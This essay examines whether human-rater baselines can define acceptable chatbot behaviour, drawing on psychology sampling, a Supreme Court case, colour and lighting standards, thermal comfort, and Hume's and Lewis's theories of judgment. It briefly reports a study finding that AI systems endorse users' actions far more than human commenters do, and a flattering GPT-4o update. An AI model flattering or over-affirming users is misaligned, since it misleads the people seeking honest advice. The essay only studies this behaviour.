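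Gava's answer is persuasive for theories, but many developers are in a different position. If passing means matching the ratings already on file, a developer knows when a chatbot has passed. Like the archaeologist, it then has a reason not to look further, since new raters can only put the pass at risk. The incentive weakens if passing means matching what the whole population would say about all the chatbot's outputs. Nobody can be certain that a chatbot has done that, and the way to find out is to collect more ratings. This is a good reason to tie a baseline to a population and not to the people who happened to answer.

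Van Fraassen published his own reply to Dellsén in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as four cases. In each, new members report things that the old members couldn't observe. The cases differ in whether the theory can accommodate the reports and whether the old members can reproduce them with instruments. If the theory can accommodate the reports, they pose no problem for it. If it can't, but instruments can reproduce them, the theory was already in trouble before the new members joined. The reports threaten the theory only if it can't accommodate them and no instrument can reproduce them. In that case, van Fraassen says, the old members may reasonably decline to count the reports as observations.

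That last step would be dangerous for a rater baseline. There is no instrument for checking whether newcomers are right to find a joke offensive, so every serious disagreement would fall into the threatening case, and the original raters could always dismiss the newcomers' judgments. Those judgments are facts about the newcomers, so it would be better to record them under a new index.

Mixing pools without saying so also makes results hard to interpret. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of a company's original raters approve of a blunt refusal, but only 30% of raters from a new office do. If the new raters make up a share $w$ of the pool, the approval rate is

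$$0.60(1 - w) + 0.30w = 0.60 - 0.30w.$$

If the company requires 50% approval, the refusal fails once the new raters exceed a third of the pool. When they reach half, approval is 45%. Someone who saw only the figures would conclude that the chatbot had become ruder, though neither its reply nor any rater's opinion has changed.

The remedy is to date each baseline and have the new pool of raters rate some of the old outputs. If the new pool also gives the old version of the chatbot 45%, the change of raters accounts for the whole fall from 60%. If it gives the old version 55%, the change of raters accounts for only 5 of the 15 points, and the new version is worse by the new raters' standards.

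### Which people psychologists had studied

Psychologists reached a similar position by examining their own data. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that their colleagues based claims about human nature on a narrow and unusual part of humanity. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population, and 68% were American. Many were students taking psychology courses.

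Henrich and his colleagues compared these groups with others wherever they could find data, including on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads at its ends point. In a study from the 1960s, American students judged two such lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled. If this is right, even vision scientists can't always assume that people differ only slightly. But in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025), Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued that culture does not produce the illusion, partly because several animal species are susceptible to it too.

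Their evidence from the ultimatum game bears more directly on what people find acceptable. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so people who refuse give up money to reject an offer they find unacceptable. American students usually offer close to half and often refuse very low offers. In some small-scale societies people accept low offers without complaint, and in a few they also refuse offers of more than half.

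These results don't contradict the finding in Many Labs 2 that effects varied little between Western and other samples. Henrich and his colleagues reported similarities between populations as well as differences, and argued that nobody can tell from one population alone which findings are universal. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who claims that a finding generalises.

In *Constraints on Generality* (2017), Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper should include a statement of the population to which its authors expect the results to apply, with reasons. The statement should also cover the materials, procedure and historical period. If the authors know of no other feature on which the result depends, they should say so.

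When authors state which population their result covers, readers can tell whether a later failure contradicts the claim. If the result fails among adults in Brazil, the authors were wrong if they had claimed it for all adults, but if they had claimed it only for American students, the failure just shows a limit on how far it generalises. Without such a statement, authors can announce a result about people in general and then, when it fails somewhere, explain that the new sample was different.

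### Claims that outrun the model

In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extended the complaint from participants to everything else in a study. He argued that psychologists state broad theories and then test them with statistical models of something much narrower. His main example was verbal overshadowing, the claim that describing a face makes it harder to recognise later. Dozens of laboratories had jointly repeated the original experiment with plenty of participants, but they all showed the same video of a bank robber. Their result was precise for that video but provided little evidence about faces in general, because another face might produce a larger effect or none.

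Yarkoni argues that a model's margin of error applies to faces in general only if the model treats the videos, like the participants, as a sample from many possible ones. Human-rater baselines have the same weakness. A developer who collects 1,000 ratings for each of ten prompts can estimate very precisely how people judge those ten prompts. But for a claim about how people judge the chatbot, the effective sample size may be closer to ten than to 10,000. An index should therefore name the items as well as the raters.

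Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç rejected Yarkoni's diagnosis in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They argued that scientists can propose a general claim as a conjecture, without deriving it from samples, and that each failed attempt to refute it lends it some support. They also argued that Yarkoni's demand is impossible to meet, because nobody can list every way of testing a psychological concept and then sample from the list.

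Both points are strong when researchers are testing a theory. A physicist, for example, doesn't need a random sample of falling objects. But a baseline such as 39% is an estimate, and no theory predicts that forum users should endorse 39% of actions instead of 30% or 60%. Only the sample connects the figure to a wider group, so a figure from a narrow sample describes only a narrow group, even if it is called a conjecture.

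### An indexed version of the sycophancy claim

The claim that AI systems affirm their users far more than humans do can serve as an example. An indexed version, with the limits that Simons and his colleagues ask for, might read:

People endorsed the asker's action in 39% of 943 clear-cut answers to English-language advice questions. Most of these answers were the most upvoted comments on three Reddit forums. Eleven AI systems, tested between March and August 2025, endorsed the action in 77% to 94% of their own clear-cut answers, as sorted by GPT-4o. Other highly upvoted comments on these forums would probably give similar results, but the data do not show how friends, speakers of other languages or people who avoid such forums would have answered.

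A newspaper could write "Chatbots side with users about twice as often as top Reddit commenters do" and leave most of the detail to the research paper. This wording tells readers whom the chatbots were compared with, which they would otherwise get wrong.

The index leaves the finding as strong as it was. It would have prevented only the step from these commenters to humans in general.

### A car chase and eight justices

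In 2001 Victor Harris, a 19-year-old driver in Georgia, fled from police who had caught him speeding. After a chase of about six minutes, a deputy, Timothy Scott, rammed his car from behind. The crash left Harris paralysed, and he sued, claiming excessive force. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled against him by eight votes to one and ended the case without a trial.

The Court relied heavily on a video from a police car. American judges may end a case before trial only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Eight justices watched the video and concluded that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's account, in which he posed little danger to others. They also put the video online. The dissenting justice, John Paul Stevens, pointed out that the lower-court judges had seen the same chase differently, so reasonable jurors might too.

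Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested the majority's claim in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). They showed the video to about 1,350 Americans from varied backgrounds and asked them how dangerous the chase had been, who was to blame and whether the police had been justified in using potentially deadly force. The survey also covered participants' income, politics and values, such as how much they valued equality.

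About three-quarters of participants agreed with the Court that the force was justified. Black participants, people on low incomes, residents of the Northeast, liberals and Democrats tended to be more favourable to Harris, as did people who placed more value on equality and social solidarity.

The Court was therefore right about what most Americans would see in the video, but wrong to treat this as what any reasonable person would see. If a quarter of the population disagrees, about 97% of randomly chosen 12-person juries will include at least one person who disagrees. The justices' near-unanimity was weak evidence that all reasonable people would agree, because nine people drawn at random from such a population would split eight to one or nine to none in the Court's favour about 30% of the time.

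The study's participants watched on their own, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors, so some might have changed their minds in a real jury room. Their disagreement also doesn't prove that both sides are reasonable, since a quarter of a population can be mistaken. Kahan and his colleagues argued that judges should ask, before calling a view unreasonable, whether an identifiable group of citizens holds it, because those citizens will otherwise conclude that the law treats them as unreasonable. They did not claim that Harris should have won.

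AI developers can make the same mistake even though they have the ratings. If 75% of raters call a reply acceptable, a developer may store the majority verdict as the correct answer and mark the other 25% as errors. Someone who later looks at the dataset will see one label and no sign of the disagreement. Recording the reply as "acceptable to 75% of US raters" would preserve the disagreement and add only one column to the dataset.

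### Whether an indexed baseline is too narrow to use

The main objection to indexing a baseline to the population that produced it is that there is no natural place to stop. A claim about people becomes a claim about Americans, then about Americans on one forum, then about those who answered in one month under one set of instructions. By then the claim only records what some people once said, and a developer can't use it to decide how a chatbot will behave tomorrow. Lakens and his colleagues raise a related objection, that nobody can list everything a result might depend on.

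Rosen's archaeologist suggests a limit on how narrowly to read a baseline. Bradley Monton and van Fraassen rejected the idea that theories need only fit what people have actually observed, because it would give scientists no reason to make new observations. A baseline that held only for ratings already on file would likewise give researchers no reason to collect new ones. An index should therefore name a population and a kind of item that include people nobody has asked and outputs nobody has rated. Such a claim goes beyond the data, and new ratings can show it to be false.

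An index needs to list only the features of the raters that might plausibly change their judgments. Country is one such feature, since approval of the same act in the Switch dilemma differed by 24 points between Germany and China. When researchers find that a feature makes no difference, they can drop it, and the claim then covers more people. The order in which people approved of the three trolley cases already has an index of 42 countries, which is broad enough for most purposes.

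A developer that sells one chatbot everywhere still has to choose one default behaviour, and it can do so even if each baseline holds only for the population that produced it. If it knows that 60% of users in one country and 30% in another find a blunt refusal acceptable, it can still decide to use one in both. But it can't describe that decision as what people find acceptable, because 70% of users in the second country do not.

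## The view that a baseline is an agreed convention, like the standard observer of light and colour

The lumen measures light by its effect on human vision. People's eyes differ, but a lamp that gives 800 lumens in Norway also gives 800 lumens in Kenya. This is because metrologists, the scientists who maintain units of measurement, agreed on a standard observer, a table of average human responses that they use in place of any actual person. A developer whose users disagree about what is acceptable might hope to treat a human-rater baseline the same way, as a shared convention that doesn't have to match any one person's judgments.

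### Seventeen observers and an older curve

In the late 1920s W. D. Wright, at Imperial College London, and J. Guild, at the National Physical Laboratory near London, separately measured how people match colours. Each of Wright's observers looked at a square about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. One half showed light of a single wavelength, and the other showed a mixture of red, green and blue light. The observer adjusted the mixture until the two halves looked the same. For some wavelengths no mixture matched, so the observer added one of the three lights to the first half instead, and Wright recorded the amount of that light as negative.

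Wright tested ten people and Guild seven. According to Broadbent's *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*, Guild finished first but published only in 1931, after he noticed that Wright's averages were almost identical to his own. The two men had used different instruments, so the agreement was good evidence that the averages did not depend on the apparatus. Individuals agreed less well. When Wright's observers matched a white light, the share of red they used ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 and the share of green from 0.32 to 0.54, because people have different amounts of yellow pigment at the centre of the retina.

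Smith and Pokorny (2003) explain in *Color Matching and Color Discrimination* that Wright and Guild had no measurements of the energy of their lights. They knew the proportions of red, green and blue in each match but not the absolute amounts. To supply the missing amounts, the International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) used a curve it had agreed in 1924, based on entirely different observations. The curve, V(λ), gives the average eye's sensitivity in daylight to each wavelength λ, as a fraction of its peak. It is 1 for green light at 555 nanometres, 0.107 for red light at 650 and 0.038 for blue light at 450.

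In 1931 the CIE combined these data into a table of three functions, $\bar{x}$, $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{z}$. For a light with power $P(\lambda)$ at each wavelength, they give three numbers:

$$X = \int P(\lambda)\,\bar{x}(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \quad Y = \int P(\lambda)\,\bar{y}(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \quad Z = \int P(\lambda)\,\bar{z}(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

Two lights match for the standard observer if they have the same $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. The CIE made $\bar{y}$ equal to V(λ), so $Y$ also measures how bright a light is.

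Guild took readings at only 36 wavelengths, but the table works for any light because colour matches can be added together. If light A matches B and light C matches D, then A and C together match B and D together. Hermann Grassmann published this rule in 1853, and it holds well for small patches of light unless they are very bright or very dim.

Language has no such rule, so nobody can work out how acceptable a reply is by adding up ratings of its words. "Good luck with that", for example, is friendly in one conversation and sarcastic in another. A developer can train a model to predict how raters would judge new replies, but someone has to check those predictions against real raters. Even a perfect table of average ratings would therefore cover far fewer cases than the CIE's table does.

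### From watts to lumens

A lamp's luminous flux is the total light it gives off, weighted by the eye's sensitivity:

$$\Phi_v = 683\ \tfrac{\text{lm}}{\text{W}} \int V(\lambda)\,\Phi_{e,\lambda}(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

where $\Phi_{e,\lambda}$ is the lamp's power in watts per unit of wavelength. One watt of green light at 555 nanometres gives 683 lumens. One watt of red light at 650 gives about 73 lumens, and one watt of blue light at 450 about 26.

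The candela is the international system's base unit for light sent in a particular direction. It equals one lumen per steradian, the unit of solid angle. *Mise en pratique for the definition of the candela* (2021), a guide from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), gives the current definition, which fixes the ratio of lumens to watts at exactly 683 for light of 540 × 10¹² hertz, the green light at the peak of V(λ).

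This definition is purely physical and covers a single frequency. Nearly all lamps emit many frequencies, so measuring them in candelas also requires V(λ). Under a 2007 agreement, the International Committee for Weights and Measures defines the units and the CIE defines the functions that describe the eye, so the functions can change while the units stay fixed.

Once a laboratory has measured a lamp's spectrum, it can calculate the lumens using the standard observer's table. Laboratories in Nairobi and Oslo will get the same number for the same lamp, within measurement error, even if nobody in either city has eyes that match the table. The figure is valid everywhere because it compares the lamp with the table. The convention can't guarantee that two lamps of 800 lumens will look equally bright to a particular person.

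### How far real eyes depart from the table

Ragoo, Farup and Wold (2024) point out in *Apparatus and method for measuring individual color-matching functions* that two lights with different spectra can match for the standard observer but look different to a real one. A manufacturer might therefore match a plastic car part to the painted part next to it by calculation, and customers might still see two colours. One cause is the lens of the eye, whose optical density rises by 38% between the ages of 20 and 60, mainly reducing the blue and violet light that reaches the retina.

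In *Variability of Spectral Tristimulus Values* (1961), Nimeroff, Rosenblatt and Dannemiller measured how much observers differ. Results from different people varied by about 10% of the average, about 5.7 times the variation between one person's repeated results, though only two people repeated their measurements. They then published a version of the standard observer that gave the variation alongside the averages.

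In 1989 a CIE committee proposed a "standard deviate observer" to show how far people's colour matches might stray from the average. *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model* (Asano, Fairchild and Blondé, 2016) reports that several researchers found this observer greatly underestimated the real differences. Asano and his co-authors built a model that generates many artificial observers, each with a slightly different lens, retinal pigment and light-sensitive cells. A designer can use it to estimate the range of people's matches instead of just the average.

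For some lights, the standard observer can even predict the reverse of what a real group sees. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of observer age and stimulus size*, showed coloured lights to 30 people in their early twenties and 30 people aged 60 to 86. The participants repeatedly chose which of two lights looked more different from a reference. The two groups' average judgments were negatively correlated, so lights that looked close to the reference to the young tended to look far from it to the old. This shows that a standard observer can fit one group well and another badly, but not that the old and young usually disagree about colour, because the researchers had picked the lights to produce the reversal. The 1931 observer fitted the older group better, and a later CIE observer fitted the younger one better.

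The standard observer also leaves out people with colour vision deficiencies, about 8.5% of men in the UK according to figures in Stockman's *Cone spectral sensitivities, colour matching functions and individual differences*. Philosophers dispute who counts as a normal perceiver, but the CIE could set the values in its table without resolving that dispute.

This variation does not refute the convention. The CIE cites differences in vision between people as a reason for having standard observers. If everyone saw alike, any healthy person could serve as the standard.

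### An error that stayed in use

The 1924 curve also underestimated the average eye's sensitivity to blue and violet light. In 1951 the American colour scientist Deane Judd proposed a correction. At 420 nanometres it raised the sensitivity from 0.0040 to 0.0175, so one watt of violet light would count as about 12 lumens instead of 2.7.

Vision scientists often use Judd's version, but it never replaced the official 1931 table, which industry kept. Stockman blames the original choice of curve, which he says "continues to plague colorimetry and photometry 100 years later". Industry probably kept the table because makers of lamps, meters and paints had already built their specifications around it. Changing it would have altered millions of published figures, even though the lamps themselves stayed the same. The error matters little for most white lamps, because violet light contributes few of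 their lumens, but it matters more for the colours of modern displays.

The CIE has revised its system mostly by adding to it. In 1964 it adopted a second colour observer for larger patches, using measurements of about 50 people in Britain and 27 in the Soviet Union. In 2006 it published a model that calculates an average observer for a chosen age and patch size. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the 2006 model generally predicted people's judgments better than the older observers did, but entering the actual age and patch size did not always give the best prediction.

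A convention can therefore misdescribe people for a century and still make laboratories agree. That is useful in trade, where buyer and seller mainly need the same number. But a baseline for chatbots is meant to keep replies acceptable to the people who read them, and an error in it would affect those readers every day. The 2006 model is a better precedent than the 1931 table because its results vary by group, and each is labelled with the group it describes.

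### A standard built from comfort ratings

Judging thermal comfort, unlike matching colours, involves a judgment of good or bad, and engineers have used a formula for thermal comfort in buildings around the world for decades. The Danish engineer P. Ole Fanger set out the formula in *Thermal Comfort* (1970), using votes from about 1,300 people, most of them American and Danish students. They sat in climate chambers and rated how they felt on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), with 0 as neutral.

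Fanger's model predicts the average vote of a large group, called the predicted mean vote (PMV), from the air temperature, the radiant heat from surfaces, the humidity, the air speed, and people's clothing and activity. It works by comparing the heat a body produces with the heat it would lose if the person were comfortable. A second formula converts the PMV into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

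$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,e^{-(0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 + 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2)}.$$

If the PMV is 0.5, halfway between neutral and slightly warm, the exponent is −0.0566 and the PPD is 10.2%. At a PMV of 0, the PPD is 5%, so under this model no temperature satisfies everyone.

The second formula contains a value judgment. Fanger counted everyone who voted −3, −2, +2 or +3 as dissatisfied, but people were rating how warm they felt, not whether they minded. Someone who felt warm and enjoyed it would vote +2 and be counted as dissatisfied. Engineers turned a reference describing how people feel into a standard by agreeing to treat certain votes as complaints.

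Fanger tested whether his student raters represented other people. American students, Danish students and elderly Danes all preferred nearly the same temperature, a little under 26°C, when they wore the same light clothing and sat still. This was better evidence than most AI baselines have, though all three groups came from rich Western countries.

In 1984 the International Organization for Standardization adopted the model as ISO 7730. The 1994 edition stated that the model was based on studies of North Americans and Europeans and also agreed well with studies of Japanese people, but that national differences might occur and needed more research. A later edition set three categories of comfort. The middle one requires a PMV between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the PPD to about 10%.

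### The challenge over women's metabolism

In *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand* (2015), Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt challenged one input to the model, people's heat production. Engineers take this from standard tables originally based on an average 40-year-old man weighing 70 kilograms. They measured 16 young women doing light office work and found that the women produced much less heat than the tables list. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt concluded that the standard values may overstate women's heat production by up to 35%. An engineer who relies on those values could make an office too cold for many women.

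Bjarne Olesen, a Danish comfort researcher, replied publicly that year on behalf of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. He said that the original experiments had included equal numbers of women and men, who preferred the same temperature when they wore the same clothes and did the same work. He objected that the new study had tested only 16 women and no men for comparison. In his view, women more often feel cold in summer offices because thermostats are set for men in suits.

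Olesen's reply answers the popular charge that engineers had asked only men what was comfortable. It is weaker against the narrower claim about the tables, because researchers could have measured women's heat production correctly even if both sexes gave the same votes in the laboratory. *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, by Thomas Parkinson, Stefano Schiavon and colleagues (2021), reports that many American offices are colder in summer than they need to be, and that women bear most of the discomfort. If so, at least part of the problem comes from how people run buildings rather than from the formula.

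The dispute also shows a weakness in any standard built on an average. Suppose half the people in an office feel neutral on average and the other half slightly cool, at −1. The average for the whole office is −0.5, and the formula gives about 10% dissatisfied. Applied to each half separately, it gives 5% and 26%, or about 16% overall. Using the office-wide average therefore understates the total and doesn't show which group bears most of the discomfort. In an extreme case, half the office could vote −2 and half +2. The average would be 0 and the formula would give 5%, although everyone would be dissatisfied by Fanger's rule.

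Field studies have since tested the model in ordinary buildings. Toby Cheung, Stefano Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV-PPD model using the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II*, found that it predicted people's votes correctly only about a third of the time. Some of these misses are expected, because the model predicts an average and many people vote differently from the average even in a laboratory. But they also found that the PPD, which is meant to predict how many people are dissatisfied, did so poorly.

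Richard de Dear and Gail Brager had already found a more systematic departure in *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference* (1998). People in buildings cooled by opening windows are comfortable over a wider range of temperatures, and the range shifts with the weather outside. In 2004 ASHRAE added a separate method for such buildings to its standard and kept the existing convention for buildings where it worked.

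### Choosing a thermometer

Conventionalists hold that some of the choices that give a measurement its meaning are matters of agreement, neither true nor false. The physicist Ernst Mach took this view of temperature. He argued that we choose a thermometer and temperature is then whatever it reads, so there is no further fact about whether we chose the right one.

Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) why this view is tempting. Makers of early thermometers filled them with mercury, alcohol or another liquid, marked the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the space between into equal steps. But liquids expand differently, so when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, we would already need a thermometer we could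 trust.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this circle by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed despite differences in construction that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he preferred them.

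A developer can apply Regnault's test to raters without knowing what is truly acceptable. It can recruit two panels from the same population in the same way, change the order of the questions for one of them, and compare the results. If the panels differ by more than chance would explain, the baseline depends on an arbitrary detail of procedure and is a poor choice even as a convention. Passing the test isn't enough, because panels would also agree on a measure that doesn't show whether a reply is acceptable, such as its word count.

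Chang thinks Mach's view leaves out how scientists improve on their first choices. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. They then used the instruments to correct the feeling, for example when lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. Later, they used newer instruments to correct the earlier ones. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each standard builds on an imperfect earlier one, and scientists judge it by whether it gives a more precise, consistent and useful picture than the last.

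The philosopher Eran Tal draws a related lesson from atomic clocks in *Making Time* (2016). The second is defined in terms of an undisturbed caesium atom, and no real atom is undisturbed. Laboratories estimate how far each of their clocks departs from this ideal and correct for it, and metrologists combine hundreds of clocks into a single world time. They can choose the definition of a second, but they still have to find out how closely each clock follows it. A company could likewise stipulate a standard panel of raters, but it would still have to find out how far other raters depart from that panel.

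### Whether acceptability meets the conditions

These cases suggest that for a convention to work, its users must know that it is a convention, someone must measure how far real people depart from it, and people must be able to revise it and check whether it suits a particular use.

Some AI standards already meet the first condition. One is *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons (Shaona Ghosh, Heather Frase and colleagues, 2025). It covers 12 categories of hazard and has a written standard for what counts as a violation. Most of its grades compare a chatbot's rate of violations with that of a reference system made from existing models. Such a grade is not a claim about what humanity accepts. A figure like the 39% endorsement rate from the sycophancy study is different, because it appears in headlines as what people do, and nobody agreed to use top Reddit comments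 as the standard.

Departures from a convention can be measured for acceptability judgments, but doing so costs more than it does for light. Vision scientists can trace most differences between observers to a few parts of the eye, so a person's age partly predicts how their matches will differ. No comparable link is known for acceptability judgments, so a developer has to pay for new ratings to learn how far each group departs from the convention.

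The history of V(λ) suggests that revising a baseline may be harder than collecting new ratings, which a company can do in a few weeks. Once developers have trained systems to meet a baseline and published their scores, a correction makes old scores incomparable with new ones and may turn a pass into a fail. If developers followed the CIE, which adds a new observer under a new name without withdrawing the old one, they could report scores against both baselines for a time.

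The check against a use is the hardest condition to meet. Users had noticed that the old curve gave poor results for some lights, which gave Judd a reason to correct it. Engineers could compare the PPD with complaints from real offices. For acceptability, user satisfaction is the obvious check, but relying on that kind of feedback led to OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. A baseline could therefore predict satisfaction but be a poor guide to good advice, or the reverse.

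A developer can avoid this difficulty by naming a narrower use, because the more general a claim of acceptability is, the less clear it is what would count as a failure. If the purpose is to stop a customer-service chatbot from insulting people, for example, complaints about insults are a fair test.

### Agreement without authority

Some people would object that even a perfect convention could not settle how an AI system should behave. *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, helps to explain why. Lewis studied situations in which people mainly want to do what others do, such as driving on the same side of the road. Left would work as well as right, and each driver has a reason to follow whichever rule the others follow. Such a rule is reasonable without any special authority behind it, because anyone who breaks it is likely to crash.

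Units of light fit this account quite well. If the CIE had chosen a slightly different curve, lamps would have different lumen ratings, and most people would be no worse off. The convention also doesn't require people whose eyes differ from the curve to see any differently.

The convention view often doesn't fit rules about conduct, because people care which rule is chosen. Someone who wants blunt medical answers is worse off when a company adopts a standard that treats them as unacceptable, and has no reason to accept that standard merely because other companies use it too. Thermal comfort is an intermediate case. Everyone in an office has to share one temperature, but someone who is cold all day can fairly ask why she should be bound by what engineers agreed.

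Defenders of conventions can reply that societies often need a fixed threshold, and that its exact position matters less. Most countries let people vote at 18 and Austria lets them vote at 16, though neither age marks a sudden improvement in judgment. But the example also supports the objection. Citizens accept the age limit partly because a parliament set it and can change it, and an agreement between a few companies has no such standing. Agreement between raters also cannot settle who could properly set a standard for AI systems.

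The convention view is therefore most convincing for choices where nearly any common rule would do, such as the wording a chatbot uses to disclose that it is a machine. Users benefit from recognising the same notice everywhere, and few would mind which notice it was. The view is less convincing for choices such as whether a chatbot may joke about religion. Even if an industry agreed on an answer and measured exactly how many people rejected it, those people would still be entitled to question the industry's right to decide.

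## The view that the right judges are qualified, not typical

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that some people's judgments deserve more weight than others', even about matters of feeling. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he argued that a person's taste can be mistaken even though beauty depends on the feelings that things cause in us. He thought that anyone who considered the minor poet John Ogilby to be Milton's equal was as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

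Hume's solution was to let qualified judges set the standard. Their verdicts count because they have knowledge, training or good conditions for judging, not because their verdicts are typical. If such judges could assess AI systems, a developer would have a better reason to follow their verdict than that other companies follow it.

### Hume's true judges

Hume said a "true judge" has five qualities: good sense, a delicate taste, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He thought few people have all five, and he took the joint verdict of those who do as the standard of taste.

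Hume explained delicacy of taste by retelling a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The key shows that the two men could taste things that others missed, but not that the wine was good or that a trace of leather made it worse. Expertise in judging chatbots has the same limit. A psychiatrist may notice that a reply encourages a delusion when a lay reader sees only kindness, but people who notice the same feature can still disagree about how much it matters.

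Hume admitted that even true judges would sometimes disagree, because they differ in temperament and in the customs of their time and country. As temperament changes with age, a reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Customs matter because we enjoy characters who resemble people we know. Hume thought that nobody is at fault in such disagreements and that no standard can resolve them.

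Hume tolerated differences in manners but not in morals. He thought readers could overlook the odd clothes in an old portrait, but that a poem describing cruelty without condemning it had a real fault, whatever the customs of the poet's time. This makes his view hard to apply to acceptability judgments, which often mix manners with morals. If a chatbot bluntly tells a grieving user that he neglected his mother, one judge may see a difference in manners, which Hume would leave unresolved, while another may see a moral fault, which he would count against the reply.

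### A judge who knows everything

The American philosopher Roderick Firth idealised the judge further. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he proposed roughly that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine them all vividly. The observer is also consistent, has no personal stake or special feelings towards particular people, and is "in other respects" normal.

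Firth's ideal observer does not exist, and he compared the idea to a frictionless machine. He found the observer's traits by looking at why we distrust our own moral judgments. For example, we hesitate to judge a quarrel when we have heard only one side, or when one of the people in it is our brother.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two ideal observers might still disagree, because knowing all the facts doesn't determine what someone cares about. By Firth's definition, an act is not right if one ideal observer approves of it and another does not, so if they disagreed about most acts, very few would be right. Firth's last trait might reduce such disagreement by making the observers more alike, but it brings back the idea of a normal person, which the appeal to ideal judges was supposed to replace.

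Developers can use Firth's idea as a test, even though they can't recruit omniscient raters. Suppose two groups of raters disagree about a chatbot's medical advice. The developer can give both groups the same medical background information and ask them again. If they now agree, ignorance caused the disagreement, but if they still disagree, recruiting better-informed raters probably won't help.

### How a definition by judges can be empty

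Hume's and Firth's proposals share a general form:

$$x \text{ is } F \iff \text{suitable judges in suitable conditions would judge } x \text{ to be } F.$$

Colour is the standard example. Something is red if and only if people with normal eyes would see it as red in daylight. Hume made the comparison himself, observing that we use "true colour" to mean the colour an object appears to have to a healthy eye in daylight.

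The formula is empty if "suitable" means "whatever it takes to get it right". In that sense, it is true that a number is prime if and only if suitable judges would judge it to be prime, but this doesn't explain what a prime number is or whom to ask. An informative formula has to describe the judges by traits we can check without first knowing whether their verdicts are correct. A colour-blindness test checks eyesight in this way, and the key in the cask did the same for the wine tasters' palates.

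A company can easily end up defining "qualified" as agreeing with the company, without noticing. Suppose it writes its own answers to 50 test questions, dismisses every annotator who disagrees with more than five of them, and then announces that qualified annotators support its policy. The selection rule made that support very likely, so it is weak evidence for the policy. The support would be better evidence if the company had chosen annotators by their scores on an independent exam of medical knowledge.

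Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, discussed how to fill in the formula when $F$ is a value. Smith suggested that an act is right if the agent would want to do it after reasoning from valid moral principles. His example is that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things being equal. This definition has content, but anyone who uses it has to know which principles are valid. Smith accepted that if no principles are valid, every claim that an act is right is strictly false, unless we change what we mean by "right".

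If we choose qualified judges by neutral traits, such as knowledge and practice, they may disagree. We can guarantee agreement by also requiring other traits, such as accepting a certain moral principle, but then we have assumed part of the answer in choosing the judges.

The formula also leaves open whether the judges' verdict makes something $F$ or is only evidence that it is. Hume's essay is hard to place on this question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* says that his archaic terminology invites conflicting readings. When doctors judge whether a chatbot's advice is medically safe, their verdict is only evidence, because the advice could harm patients even if every doctor approved it. It is much less clear what could show that all the qualified judges were wrong about whether a joke is in good taste.

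### Who "we" are

David Lewis proposed a definition of value with the same form in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999). He held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning when we imagine it as fully as we can. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker can crave cigarettes without valuing them.

Lewis then asked who "we" are. If "we" means everyone, there may be hardly any values, because people differ in what they are disposed to value. If it means a smaller group, each group has its own values, and people who seem to contradict each other may not be. When someone in Oslo says "we find this reply acceptable" and someone in Nairobi says "we don't", both can be right. They have a real dispute only if they must share one chatbot, or if one of them meant to speak for everybody.

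Lewis answered that a speaker makes several claims at once. The boldest is that all of humanity is disposed to value the thing. Weaker claims cover most people today, then the people in the conversation, and finally only the speaker. The speaker hopes that the boldest claim is true and falls back on a weaker one if it is false. Lewis called his general position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*).

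This realistically describes how people talk and how they use human-rater baselines. Retreating to a weaker claim is harmless in conversation because the other person hears the retreat, but readers of a published figure are usually unaware of it.

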